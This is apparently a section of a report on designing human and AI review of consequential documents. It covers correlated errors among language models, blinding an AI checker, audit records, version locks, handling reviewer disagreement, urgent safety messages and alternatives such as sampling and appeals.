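Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. This matters for a second check because a shared wrong answer looks like confirmation, whereas a different one would at least reveal a problem. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate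 models, even when they came from different companies. A model grading other models' answers tended to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested something closer to document review. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of models and r the average correlation:

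effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about one item in eleven. Some of those errors are debatable, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagreed about.

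A majority vote can also discard a correct answer. For 98.4% of the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A company could do better by sending any disagreement between models to a person. Fifteen models would disagree very often, so using two or three would be more practical.

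Choosing models that differ seems to help a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that groups of models selected for diversity gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks than groups of similar ability. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100, on a very hard exam, where the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered. On a test of common misconceptions, the reduction was only 0.18 per 100.

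Shared failures may be worse in open-ended tasks, such as drafting a letter, than in choosing from a list. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 models and found that none of them could correctly answer some open-ended maths, coding and science questions. Correlations between pairs of models understated how often this happened by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. Such shared failures almost never happened on multiple-choice questions. Newer models have replaced many of those in these studies, but if more accurate models continue to share more of their errors, using better models won't make a second model independent of the first.

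The AI checker also needs blinding. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view. Its list still included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when the doctor's answers came with the case, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen any answers. The warehouse company should therefore give the checker the folder and the letter, but not the manager's approval or the first AI's summary, and ask it to list any records that the letter leaves out or contradicts.

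A strict AI checker can create a lot of work. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that instructions designed to make models find errors also led them to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs. Suppose a checker wrongly flagged sound letters at that rate in a batch of 1,000, of which 20 were faulty, and caught all 20. It would also flag about 366 sound ones. The adviser would have to read only 386 letters instead of 1,000, but with about 18 false alarms for every real error, they may soon start dismissing the flags.

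Citation checks are the most reliable use of software here, because a program can search a database for a case and compare a quotation with the original text. Even so, the AI agent that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested missed most wrong page references. A match shows only that the case exists and contains the quoted words. Someone still has to judge whether the case supports the argument and look for cases the filing should have cited, like those missing from the *JMOR* draft.

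### What records can show

A signature shows only that someone signed. Software can record much more, but people can produce most of the same traces without reviewing anything.

| Record | What it can reveal | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Sources opened | The reviewer never saw a crucial page | Open every file without reading it |
| Changes made | The reviewer found something to correct | Change a few harmless words |
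| Rejection rate | A reviewer approves almost everything | Reject letters for trivial faults |
| Time spent | The approval came too quickly | Leave the folder open over lunch |
| Planted errors caught | The reviewer's miss rate | Learn to recognise the fakes |
| Version approved | Someone changed the file after approval | Put the changes in an attachment |

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine time stamps for signs of inattention, though one decision will rarely prove automation bias. It is easier to show from such records that a reviewer skipped the checks than that she did them. If the adviser approved a letter 40 seconds after it arrived and never opened the folder, she can't have checked the warnings. But a folder left open for half an hour doesn't show whether she checked them or was making phone calls.

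A very low rejection rate is also a reason to look more closely. Agudo and colleagues cite figures from Catalonia, where prison officials disagreed only 3.2% of the time with a tool that predicts reoffending, although only 18% of the inmates it rated high-risk went on to reoffend. Setting a target for rejections would be a mistake, because an adviser who has to reject 5% of letters will reject that many whether or not they are the faulty ones. Green notes that some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that no human is really deciding. This pushes people to overrule the algorithm more often, and they tend to do so badly.

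A version lock ties approval to one exact file. The software calculates a digital fingerprint from the file's contents, and the fingerprint changes if anyone alters a single character. The software stores each approval with the fingerprint and releases the letter only if both approvals match the file about to go out. This prevents a lawyer from checking one draft and filing another. Even a corrected comma requires two new approvals, which takes time, but software can limit the work by showing reviewers only what has changed. Exempting "minor" edits would be risky because a small edit, such as adding the word "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

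The lock should cover attachments and the source folder too. If the appeal panel's decision reaches the folder after the adviser has approved the letter, her approval is out of date even though the letter hasn't changed. The software could cancel both approvals whenever someone adds a document to the folder. Administrators can usually override such locks, so the company should record each override and have someone outside the department review it.

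### When the reviewers disagree

Under dual approval, the letter doesn't go out if the reviewers disagree. If the adviser finds two live warnings and the manager insists on three, they should first look at the folder together, which will settle most factual disputes in minutes. If they still disagree, a third person should decide, as in breast screening programmes that use arbitration. That person should see the records and both sets of reasons, and shouldn't be someone who wants the clerk gone. If the more senior reviewer decided instead, a manager senior to the adviser could send the letter without her approval.

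The company should also make it as easy to object as to approve. Green mentions agencies that require staff to write a justification and get a supervisor's approval before overriding an algorithm, and calls for research on whether this helps. The requirement may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing quicker than objecting. Asking reviewers for a short written reason whether they approve or reject a letter would be fairer.

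Withholding a document can also do harm. Delaying an employee's dismissal by a few days costs the company some wages, but if a court filing misses its deadline, the client may lose the case. If two lawyers disagree about one citation an hour before the deadline, they can usually remove the disputed passage and file the rest.

Urgent safety content needs its own rule. Suppose a maintenance engineer discovers that a press can restart while someone is reaching inside it. One qualified person should be able to tell staff immediately to stop using the press. A second person can check the message within the hour, and the company can send a correction to the same people if necessary. A message saying the press is safe to use again should wait for both approvals, because someone could lose a hand if it is wrong.

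The cautious choice isn't always clear in an emergency. Telling patients to stop taking a medicine may be as dangerous as letting them continue, so a hospital should prepare messages for likely emergencies and have two people approve the wording in advance. If urgent messages can skip the second check, staff will be tempted to call ordinary messages urgent. The hospital can discourage this by reviewing every use of the exemption and withdrawing it from departments that abuse it.

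### Alternatives to a second approval

Checking a sample of letters after they are sent takes much less time than giving every letter a second review. If the company sends 1,000 letters a year, reviewing each for half an hour takes 500 hours, while a thorough one-hour check of 100 randomly chosen letters takes 100. Reviewers can read without the pressure of a queue and may notice patterns that can't be seen in a single letter, such as an assistant repeatedly counting withdrawn warnings as live. The company can then search for other employees affected by the same error.

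A sample can miss rare errors, though. If 100 sampled letters contain no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. Sampling also comes too late for people whose letters were wrong, and it doesn't help anyone whose letter wasn't sampled. It suits high-volume documents with reversible effects, such as routine shift changes, better than dismissals or dosing instructions.

An appeal brings in someone who, like the clerk, has a strong reason to check and may know the facts better than either reviewer. But Green objects that appeals put the burden on people after a decision has harmed them, that many of these people lack the knowledge or means to appeal, and that a remedy may take a long time. Letting people correct the record before the decision avoids part of this problem, but it doesn't help people unlikely to notice the error, such as job applicants who never see their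 ranking.

The company could also stop using AI for the task. Under Green's proposal, people should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is unreliable. If the decision needs little discretion and the tool is reliable, the tool can do most of the work. In all other cases, people should do most of the work and use the tool only where rigorous research shows a benefit.

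Counting live warnings needs almost no discretion, so an ordinary personnel database can do it without a language model, provided someone records each appeal decision when it is made. The manager should read the health note and decide without an AI recommendation whether hospital treatment excuses a late arrival, because that decision needs a great deal of discretion. He could write the letter from a standard template that takes the count from the database.

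Avoiding AI removes its errors but not the ones people make without it. The doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues scored 75% with conventional resources, at least seven points lower than with AI. A hospital that banned the tool because doctors sometimes accept its mistakes could end up with more wrong diagnoses. The warehouse would lose less by giving up its assistant, because a database and a template can replace most of what it did, and the manager had to read the folder anyway.
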